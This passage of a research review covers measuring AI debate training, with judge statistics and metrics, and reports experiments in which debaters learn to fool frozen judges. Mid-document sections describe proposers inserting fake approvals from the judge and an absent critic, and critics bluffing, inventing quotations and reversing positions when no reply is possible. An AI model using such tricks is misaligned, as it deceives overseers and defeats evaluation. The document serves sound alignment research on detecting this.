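Suppose a panel is right about 75% of the time at one checkpoint, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 79% at a later one. With different questions at each checkpoint and independent verdicts, the number of verdicts per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.04² ≈ 1,730

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The comparison takes about 3,460 verdicts in all.

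Much of the noise comes from the questions, since some are easy and others defeat almost everyone. Using the same questions at both checkpoints removes this difference in difficulty, and only the questions whose verdicts change between right and wrong then carry information. If b is the share that go from wrong to right and c the share that go the other way, the variance term in brackets becomes b + c − (b − c)². A four-point rise means that b − c = 0.04, so the cost depends on how many verdicts change in total:

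| Share of questions whose verdict changes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 35.5% (as if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated) | 1,730 |
| 20% | 970 |
| 12% | 580 |

Ideally, a different member of the panel judges each question the second time, because someone who remembers the first debate has an advantage. This brings back some noise from differences between individuals, so a pilot is needed to measure how often verdicts really change.

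If each verdict takes ten minutes and costs about £17 an hour, close to what Carro and colleagues paid in their main debate experiment, the unpaired comparison costs about £9,800 and the 12% case about £3,300. Anchors add to these costs. With 100 anchors and 12% of verdicts changing, the drift estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to raise an alarm but too rough to correct a four-point difference. At these prices, a human panel can compare a few checkpoints but can't supply the reward for every training step.

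Keeping only confident verdicts is wasteful. When Carro and colleagues kept verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. If judges grew more confident over time, the filter would also select a different mix of debates.

### Whether a model can stand in for people

The cost of a human panel makes a model judge an attractive substitute, and Carro and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of one. They report five experiments with 507 participants, although the groups in their results tables add up to 493. Each participant chose between two general claims about a technology, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't, and then between two specific claims about it. In the main experiment, participants then read a three-round debate over the specific claims and chose again.

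The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was measured on 92 people. Nineteen of them moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way, and the difference remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). The final accuracy is still modest. With 53 of 92 people right, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The three other experiments tested whether a debate helped people answer a related question and whether discussion with other judges helped.

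In some runs, Carro and colleagues removed most of the models' head start by instructing them to hold either the true or the false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.3% to 50.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. The contrast is sharper among judges who began with the false belief. People in that group improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, Gemini improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, and Claude fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models may have resisted changing their answers partly because they were following the prompt, which told them to hold a belief and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. But Gemma-3-4B, a small model with no such instruction, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

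The same debates that helped people judge made some of the models judge worse. This is more damaging than a constant bias, which would leave the ranking of checkpoints unchanged. A researcher who wants to replace a panel with a model therefore needs to have both of them judge the same transcripts, from early and late checkpoints, and check whether their verdicts change in the same way. The debaters in this study had no debate training, so we can't tell from its results whether the gap between people and models would widen as debaters learned to win.

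## Scoring checkpoints and reading the results

Whether the judge is a model or a panel, researchers score each checkpoint using the debaters' answers to a fixed set of questions kept out of training, the judge's verdicts and, in an experiment, an answer key. They can compute reward, win rates and ratings from the verdicts alone, even for questions that nobody can answer, but they need the answer key for the other measures.

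### Four counts

In a game with a proposer and a critic, the judge accepts or rejects an answer that is either right or wrong. Every result therefore falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP): correct answers that the judge accepts
- false negatives (FN): correct answers that the judge rejects
- false positives (FP): wrong answers that the judge accepts
- true negatives (TN): wrong answers that the judge rejects

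With N answers in all, the basic measures are:

- proposer's reward = (TP + FP) / N
- proposer accuracy = (TP + FN) / N
- judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- wrongful acceptance = FP / (FP + TN), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts
- wrongful rejection = FN / (TP + FN), the share of correct answers that the judge rejects

The reward formula takes one yes-or-no verdict per answer, so if the judge votes several times, the researcher needs a rule for ties. The researcher also needs to log penalties separately. The rewards that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 included deductions for bad formatting and overlong critiques. If the log shows only the total reward, a model that merely learns to avoid such deductions will seem to be winning more verdicts.

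The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts carry no information about the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. It falls when a judge becomes too lenient or too harsh, which makes it useful in a game where either player might be fooling the judge. To smooth a noisy curve, it's better to add up the counts from neighbouring training steps and compute one MCC from the totals than to average separate MCCs, because averaging gives a step with few answers as much weight as a step with many.

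### When reward rises and everything else gets worse

Here is an invented run, with 1,000 answers at each of two checkpoints:

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 540 | 560 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 80 | 300 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 320 | 120 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Proposer accuracy | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.86 | 0.68 |
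| Wrongful acceptance | 20% | 71% |
| Wrongful rejection | 10% | 3% |
| MCC | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The proposer's answers got slightly worse during this run, and the judge now accepts most of the wrong ones, but the reward alone makes the run look like it is going very well. The wrongful rejection rate improved, but a judge that accepted every answer would have a rate of 0%.

A formula that Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, apply to AI judges in general makes it possible to split the rise in reward into its causes:

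reward = (1 − wrongful rejection) × share correct + wrongful acceptance × share wrong

At the start, the reward is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.62. If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, the small fall in correct answers would have lowered the reward to 0.606. Changes in the judge's errors therefore added 0.254 to the reward. Of that, 0.216 came from accepting more of the wrong answers and 0.038 from accepting more of the correct ones.

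The same formula shows how well a judge can compare checkpoints. If its error rates are constant, a difference in proposer accuracy appears in the reward multiplied by a number called Youden's J:

J = 1 − wrongful acceptance − wrongful rejection

A judge with constant error rates still ranks the checkpoints correctly, but it shrinks the gaps between them. In the example, J falls from 0.70 to 0.25. A ten-point rise in answer accuracy would raise the reward by seven points at the early error rates, but by only two and a half at the later ones. J is also the average extra reward a proposer earns for being right. By the later checkpoint, a wrong answer earns 0.71 on average and a correct one 0.97, so the proposer gains much less from solving the problem.

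MCC and J usually move together, but not always. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rewrites MCC in a form equivalent to this:

MCC = J × √((share correct × share wrong) / (share accepted × share rejected))

The square root is close to 1 at the start of the example and 1.42 later, so the later MCC of 0.36 makes the judge look better than its J of 0.25 does. MCC can also make a judge look worse. Suppose the judge's error rates stay at the original 20% and 10% while the proposer's accuracy rises to 95%. J stays at 0.70 and judge accuracy rises from 0.86 to about 0.90, but MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.45. A researcher who took any fall in MCC as proof of judge hacking would mistake the proposer's improvement for hacking. With the same error rates, a smaller rise in proposer accuracy, from 65% to 75%, lowers MCC by only about 0.02. Reporting the two error rates next to MCC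 removes the ambiguity.

All this applies to games where the judge rules on a single answer. When two debaters defend rival answers and exactly one is right, plain judge accuracy is usually enough, as long as the correct answer appears equally often on each side.

### Correcting the reward with a small labelled sample

Researchers with a few known answers can estimate proposer accuracy without labelling everything. They measure the judge's two error rates on the labelled sample and work backwards from the reward:

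estimated proposer accuracy = (reward − wrongful acceptance) / J

At the start of the example, this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60, which is correct. Error rates measured before training can't safely be reused at later checkpoints, even though the judge is frozen. At the later checkpoint, the old rates give (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 0.94, when the true value is 0.58. The corrected value rises by 34 points while the true value falls by two, and it is further from the truth than the uncorrected reward of 0.86.

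Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data from grading single answers, without debate or training. Two judge models graded multiple-choice answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models made a comparison on one subject come out confidently negative, although the true difference was positive.

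Two checkpoints of one debater probably resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do. But training changes the transcripts, which can change even a frozen judge's error rates, so each checkpoint in an important comparison needs its own labelled sample. Even with these labels, a poor judge makes the estimate imprecise. Sampling error is proportional to 1/J, so it nearly triples when J falls from 0.70 to 0.25.

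### Win rates and Elo ratings

Cross-play means matches between different debaters, such as two checkpoints. A debater's win rate is the share of its matches in which the fixed judge sides with it. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran each pairing twice with the answers swapped and averaged the two win rates. It also showed the judge every transcript in both speaking orders.

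With many checkpoints, a full set of win rates becomes hard to read. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, reduces it to one number per player. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the model predicts that the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater is expected to win 50% of debates against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. A program chooses the ratings that best fit the observed results. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so one debater's rating can be set to zero as a reference.

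A debater's rating depends on the judge as well as the debater. When Khan and colleagues had other models judge the same matches, the ratings changed, and stronger judges produced larger rating gaps between debaters. If the judge changes halfway through a run, a widening gap between checkpoints may only mean that the new judge tells good arguments from bad ones more reliably. Proposers and critics also need separate ratings, because they do different jobs and one role may be easier to win.

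Ratings are worth testing against chance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compares its fitted ratings with a model in which every match is a coin flip. Ratings that pass this test can still have two problems that matter for checkpoints.

Elo assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. If three players beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, Elo gives all three the same rating and gives each an even chance of winning every match. Near-copies of a player, such as checkpoints saved a few steps apart, can also distort the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time, because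 the many close matches against B outweigh the lopsided one between A and C.

According to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Elo can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if, for any three players, the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C equal those of A beating C. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. In the example above, the first two results imply that A should beat C 57% of the time, but the actual rate is 90%, so Elo cannot reproduce all three results exactly.

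It is safer to publish the whole grid of win rates and treat Elo as a summary of it. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, does this with 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones there, but a single rising curve would have hidden the exceptions.

### Playing late debaters against early ones

Self-play training assumes that a player that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. The assumption fails when cycling occurs.

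Researchers can check this in debate by matching checkpoints from far apart in the run against each other under one fixed judge. Suppose the step-200 debater beats the step-100 debater 60% of the time, and the step-100 debater beats the original 60% of the time. If skill had risen steadily, the step-200 debater should beat the original about 69% of the time. If it wins only 45%, it has lost some ability that the original had.

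The choice of opponents determines what kind of progress the test can detect. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025), a study of simulated predator and prey robots, distinguishes progress against recent opponents, all past opponents and every possible opponent. Nobody can test progress against every possible opponent directly, so Nolfi and Pagliuca estimate it with opponents from independent training runs. Opponents from later in the same run give a further indication. A debate researcher can do the same kind of test by training a second run with a different random seed.

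In 2026, Kenton and colleagues matched checkpoints against opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in training. They held the critic fixed to see whether newer proposers won more often, and held the proposer fixed to test critics the same way, which showed when each player stopped improving. They saw no clear cycling, but a cycle that took half the run to complete would look like steady progress in every comparison between nearby checkpoints. A few matches between checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of training would be a stronger test and would take little extra compute.

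Even a full grid can't rule out cycling, because the strategy that would complete the cycle may be missing from it. In a grid with only rock and paper, for example, paper would look like the better player. A debater that has found a phrase that reliably sways the judge will also beat all its predecessors, even if its arguments are no better.

### The grid of debaters and judges

If the judge also changes during a run, researchers can expand the earlier table of early and late debaters and judges into a full grid, with a row for each debater checkpoint and a column for each saved version of the judge. Each cell gives that judge's accuracy on that checkpoint's self-play debates. Differences down a column show the effect of the debaters because the judge is fixed, while differences along a row show how the judge's changes affect accuracy on the same debates.

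Scoring every checkpoint with every judge requires only one set of debates per checkpoint, because all the judges can read the same saved transcripts. For example, ten checkpoints and three judges require ten sets of debates and thirty sets of verdicts.

Anthropic's 2023 run with a trained judge, which Ansh Radhakrishnan wrote up, is an early example. On 500 held-out questions, the judge scored 73.1% at the start, 74.7% at step 25 and 77.7% at step 50. A second set of judges trained on the same questions but saw only the question and the two answers. They scored 67.2%, 66.0% and 67.0% at the same points. The debate-reading judge's lead grew from about 6 points to about 11, so it had learned to get more out of the debates, not just picked up hints about which answers tend to be correct.

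With 500 questions, some of these differences could be chance. The judges answered the same questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question in such cases. With one verdict per question, and assuming the verdict changed on 12% of questions, as in the cheapest case in the human-panel calculation, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% is then about three standard errors and probably real, while the step from 73.1% to 74.7% is about one and could easily be chance. If the two judges' results were unrelated, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, and even the full rise of 4.6 points would be only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over several debates per question would reduce the error somewhat.

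Several debates on one question don't count as several independent questions. When Kenton and colleagues estimated in 2026 which method reached the highest accuracy, they treated repeated attempts at a problem as independent, and they acknowledge that this made their probabilities overconfident. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake by resampling whole questions to estimate uncertainty. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A debate researcher can do the same by scoring one checkpoint twice with fresh debates. If the difference between the two scores is statistically significant, something is wrong with the error bars or the pipeline.

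### Winning and truth

Results along the other direction of Anthropic's grid were disappointing. Debater Elo rose with training, and rose further when the debater wrote several arguments and submitted the one the judge found most convincing. But no version of the judge was clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Arnesen and colleagues later cited this work as a case where debate training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

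Anthropic suggested that its models might not yet have been capable enough. The format may also have been a reason, because each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's. With no rebuttal, the set-up was closer to double consultancy than to the debates in most later experiments.

Judge accuracy does not necessarily rise as debaters become more persuasive. When two copies of a debater defend assigned answers, judge accuracy is the win rate of the copy assigned the correct answer. Training raises it only if better arguing helps that copy more than it helps the opponent.

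Khan and colleagues measured this by giving each debater two ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Without training any models, they made 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models, mostly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model without access to the source text rated most persuasive. The questions were about stories that the judge couldn't read. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a bigger advantage when defending the correct answer, and the judge was more accurate when such debaters debated copies of themselves.

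Selecting for persuasive arguments made the same judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, where there is no opponent. In consultancy, the selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, so the judge's accuracy fell as the consultants' win rate rose.

The encouraging half of this result was weaker in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, where stronger debaters raised judge accuracy only marginally. The link was visible on tasks where debaters could quote from a text, and weaker on questions with no text, where the debaters also differed less in strength. Khan and colleagues' debaters could present quotations that a program had checked against the story, so a dishonest debater couldn't forge them. This may explain much of the advantage Khan and colleagues found. On a new task, a researcher should plot judge accuracy against debater rating,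 with one point per checkpoint, before assuming that stronger debaters are more truthful.

### Common patterns and their likely causes

The counts can narrow down the possible causes of a change but are rarely enough to identify a single one. Judge hacking and distribution shift can raise the same error rate, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell them apart. In the table, "error rates" means the rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection.

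| What changes | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and proposer accuracy rise, error rates stay level | The proposer answers better | Whether the gain is larger than the noise |
| Reward rises, proposer accuracy is flat or falling, wrongful acceptance rises | The proposer is exploiting the judge, or its solutions have become too hard to follow | Accepted wrong answers, for a repeated trick |
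| Reward is flat or falling, proposer accuracy is flat or rising, wrongful rejection rises | The critic is exploiting the judge | The critiques of correct answers that the judge rejected |
| Both error rates rise | The judge can no longer follow the arguments | The judge's accuracy with only the question and answer |
| MCC falls, error rates stay level | The share of correct answers has changed, and the judge hasn't become less reliable | Youden's J |
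| Late debaters beat early ones, judge accuracy in self-play is flat | Persuasiveness has grown equally on the true and false sides | Separate ratings for correct and wrong answers |
| Late debaters beat middle ones and middle ones beat early ones, but late ones lose to early ones | Cycling | More pairings between distant checkpoints |
| Verdicts on old, saved transcripts shift by more than the usual vote-to-vote noise | The judge isn't really frozen | Model version, prompt and scoring code |

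## How debaters learn to exploit a frozen judge

A debater can learn to deceive the judge without planning to. If the judge accepts a few wrong answers because they sound confident, training makes the debater sound slightly more confident at the next step. A human judge might notice the pattern after a few dozen such cases, but a frozen judge keeps rewarding it.

Which trick becomes common first depends on its exposure, at least in the single-model runs of Lyu and colleagues. A learned trick also tends to work on new questions. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this in 2026 when they cut their training set to a fifth of its size. The gap in reward between familiar and new problems widened a lot for a model trained on true answers, but only a little for one trained on a judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same whatever the question, while mathematical skill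 is more specific. If so, rising reward on held-out questions is not evidence against hacking.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) isolated the effect in a single model with no critic. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the results. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Because training also changed the model's judging, Zhou scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original model as well. This copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

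Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. With normal reasoning, the models got 76–88% of problems right, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only 9–13 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that rarely errs has little to gain by fooling the judge.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers measured this pattern in reward models before they used language models as judges. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses and gives each response a single score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how hard a developer can optimise against such a model before true quality suffers. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters,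 the "gold" model, in place of human raters.

Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one smaller model at a time. The small model was in effect the training judge, and the gold model was a frozen reference judge that also served as ground truth. The scores that the small model gave the language model's responses kept rising, while the gold model's scores for them rose at first and then fell.

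They described the curves with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved. The gain in gold score, R, is then

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n quality peaks at a distance of d = 5 with a gain of 2.5, then falls back to its starting level at d = 10. Under reinforcement learning, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results at n = 60,000.

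Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the true score fell. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original version helped no more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues also estimated that covering the same distance d in k stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, would raise the final gain by βd log k if α and β stayed constant from stage to stage.

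They blamed the fall mainly on responses drifting away from the kind the reward model was trained on. Their GPT-3 models weren't capable of deliberate manipulation, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that are.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. They found that the safe divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling it therefore requires squaring the size of the dataset, which makes collecting more labels an expensive defence. The law doesn't give a stopping point for a debate judge that is a prompted language model, because it wasn't trained on a countable set of comparisons.

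### The judge without a critic

Kenton and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2026 with much more capable models. Their debaters were Gemini 2.5 Flash-class models, and the frozen judge was the weaker Flash Lite. In the runs without a critic, reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, as did the judge's MCC.

One late solution shows how the model was winning. In the problem, nine letters reach an office during the day in the order 1 to 9. Each goes on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed.

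The proposer counted the 2⁷ possible sets of earlier letters still in the pile, assumed that letter 9 would always come next, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are done. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which was padded with invented approvals from the judge and from a critic who wasn't taking part ("Bob can't find flaws") and ended in fragments about being rewarded.

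About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Although the judge's weights never changed, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, apparently because the proposer had learned to write solutions that discouraged checking.

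A judge that works out its own answer first is much harder to fool in this way. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. This works when the judge can solve the problems, as Zhou's usually could. A judge weaker than the proposer would reject correct answers that it couldn't reach itself, which are the ones debate is supposed to help with.

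Kenton and colleagues tried two other fixes without a critic. In a preliminary test, asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking. Where some true answers are known, giving the judge a few of them may help more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), another single-model experiment, accuracy also collapsed late in training while reward rose, but giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

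### What a critic changed

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer with a critic than without one, and proposer accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). The comparison uses three runs without a critic, four debate runs with slightly different settings, and one run on true answers.

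The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the lack of a later decline. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. A method that stays near its peak is therefore more useful in practice than one that peaks slightly higher and then declines.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. On a curve like Gao and colleagues', a model that moves more slowly stays near the peak for longer. Slower training could therefore explain part of why accuracy held, but it can't easily explain why debate's peak was higher. Plotting accuracy against distance from the starting model, instead of against training steps, would help separate the effect of slower training from the effect of debate itself.

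The transcripts give some independent support for the critic's role. Solutions from late in the debate runs didn't contain the invented approvals, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge continued to work through the solution step by step. The critic had learned to point out steps the proposer really had skipped. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of the eight votes.

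Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped further. With that rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it had been under the normal judge with a critic but no rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate, which suggests that how fast a judge's MCC declines may matter more than where it starts.

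The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that, in debates without training, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and removing rebuttals barely changed the judge's score. An extra round seems worthwhile mainly when the judge is performing poorly.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic, like the proposer, has a reason to fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit in preliminary runs, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge seemed to treat longer critiques as stronger.

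They stopped this by limiting the critique's length, stating the limit in the prompt and adding a penalty that grew with each excess word. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, with similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A critic may need several hundred words to explain a subtle error in a long proof. If the length limit doesn't allow that many, the judge will miss the error, and the proposer will learn that subtle errors go unpunished. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap to 77.3% comes from critiques that were too short. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players, and they would like a less crude restraint than a length limit.

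Even within the limit, critics relied on bold type, capital letters and talk of irrefutable flaws. Against the weakened judge, they invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. In a post about the experiment, the Google DeepMind team attributed the critic's advantage to going second. The proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack, while the critic can read the solution and then choose the attack most likely to work on it.

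A concurrent experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss in their paper, also used mathematics problems, a proposer, a critic and a weaker frozen judge, but its outcome was less reassuring. The debaters were copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional terms. In a longer version with two critic turns, it first called the solution correct, then denounced it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising and ended above that of a model trained against the same judge with no critic. These results come from one random seed.

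| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | competition mathematics with room to improve | the harder levels of an older, easier set (MATH) |
| Limit on a critique | 50, 100 or 150 words | 768 tokens, very roughly 550 words |
| Last speaker | critic, or proposer if there was a rebuttal | critic |
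| Judge's agreement with the answer key | held much longer than without a critic | fell sharply after about 50 steps in the longer version |
| Proposer accuracy | rose, then held | rose throughout |

### Why the two experiments differ

A key difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model had almost mastered its problems before training began. They suspect this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems could also explain the critic's behaviour. When a proposer is right 90% of the time, an honest critic facing a perfect judge can win only one debate in ten. To win any of the others, a critic has to get a correct answer rejected. The Gemini proposer started out wrong on more than a third of its problems, so its critic could get a good deal of reward by pointing out real errors. This explanation fits the Qwen runs imperfectly, though,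 because the token limit would have made the proposer err more often than the model's full ability suggests.

Speaking last can't by itself explain how the critic exploits the judge, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge still performed well. Speaking last probably does more harm when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did better once the proposer could reply, and the Qwen critic's late reversal depended on the proposer being unable to reply.

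The evidence for length is more direct. When Kenton and colleagues removed their critic's word limit, the critic dominated the game, so the looser limit in the Qwen runs could explain much of the difference. The judge's strength probably contributed too. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was easily swayed by bluffing much like the Qwen critic's. When the Qwen experiment used a second, stronger judge, the same trend appeared, but more slowly and less severely.

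No published experiment varies these factors one at a time. A good first step would be to repeat the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit on the critic, which would take few resources and show whether a short critique is enough to protect a weak judge.

### Whether the critic needs training

Training two players is slower and less stable than training one. A developer could train only the proposer if an off-the-shelf critic with a good prompt were good enough, but the evidence on whether it is conflicts.

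Arcadia Alignment studied the question without training, using best-of-n selection as a cheap substitute. For each of 28 questions in coding, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers could then vary how strongly they optimised each player by changing n. With N solutions ranked from worst (1) to best (N), best-of-n picks the one at rank r with probability

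(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the solution the judge scores highest is chosen about 18% of the time, compared with 2% under random selection. The researchers applied the same formula to critiques, with the ranking reversed, to imitate a critic trained to lower the proposer's score. They scored each solution against the selected critiques, then selected among the solutions.

On coding and formal proofs, judge hacking appeared when only the proposer was optimised, and adding a critic reduced it. Optimising the critic as well made almost no difference to proposer accuracy. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on coding problems with a rebuttal.

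Despite the average result, a stronger critic helped on five of ten coding questions, usually because it could compute an input on which the program failed. One such question asked for the expected number of steps in a random walk that visits every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the supplied example. A weak critic tried two arms of length 1, miscalculated, and concluded that the formula was right. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic tried the same case and said that the true value was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the proposer's score fell to zero.

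The formula is wrong there, but the true value is 5. The winning critique contained an arithmetic error, and the judge, which had to answer in a single word with no working, accepted it. The verdict was correct only because the critic was attacking a bad formula. A critic could have used an equally confident false calculation against a correct formula.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training, that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Their results with frozen critics were similar to or worse than those with no critic. But they describe these runs as preliminary and give few details, so it's hard to know whether better prompts would have changed the result.

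Wu and colleagues (2026) also found in *RLAC* that trained critics beat fixed ones at improving factual writing and code. Their critic names a point that is probably wrong, and an external validator checks it. The critic can't win by rhetoric, so the result shows that a trained critic gets better at finding errors. It is weak evidence about what happens when the critic can also get better at fooling a judge.

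These findings may be compatible. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together act as one larger fixed judge. This combined judge has fewer weaknesses than the original, but its weaknesses don't change during the run, and a proposer under enough optimization pressure should find them. Arcadia Alignment's selection among 50 solutions applies far less pressure than a long training run. The researchers say that a trained critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the untrained one. Their method also treats each question separately, so it can't reproduce tricks that a proposer learns on one question and reuses on others. If this explanation is right, a fixed critic would help early in a run and fail later. A long run with a fixed critic and a known answer key could test this.

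Training doesn't guarantee a helpful critic either. Kenton and colleagues gave a critic known answers in two further experiments. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change. A judge that is easy to mislead can also be hard to persuade of the truth, and both faults push the critic towards bluffing.

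### Whether a misled judge matters if answers improve

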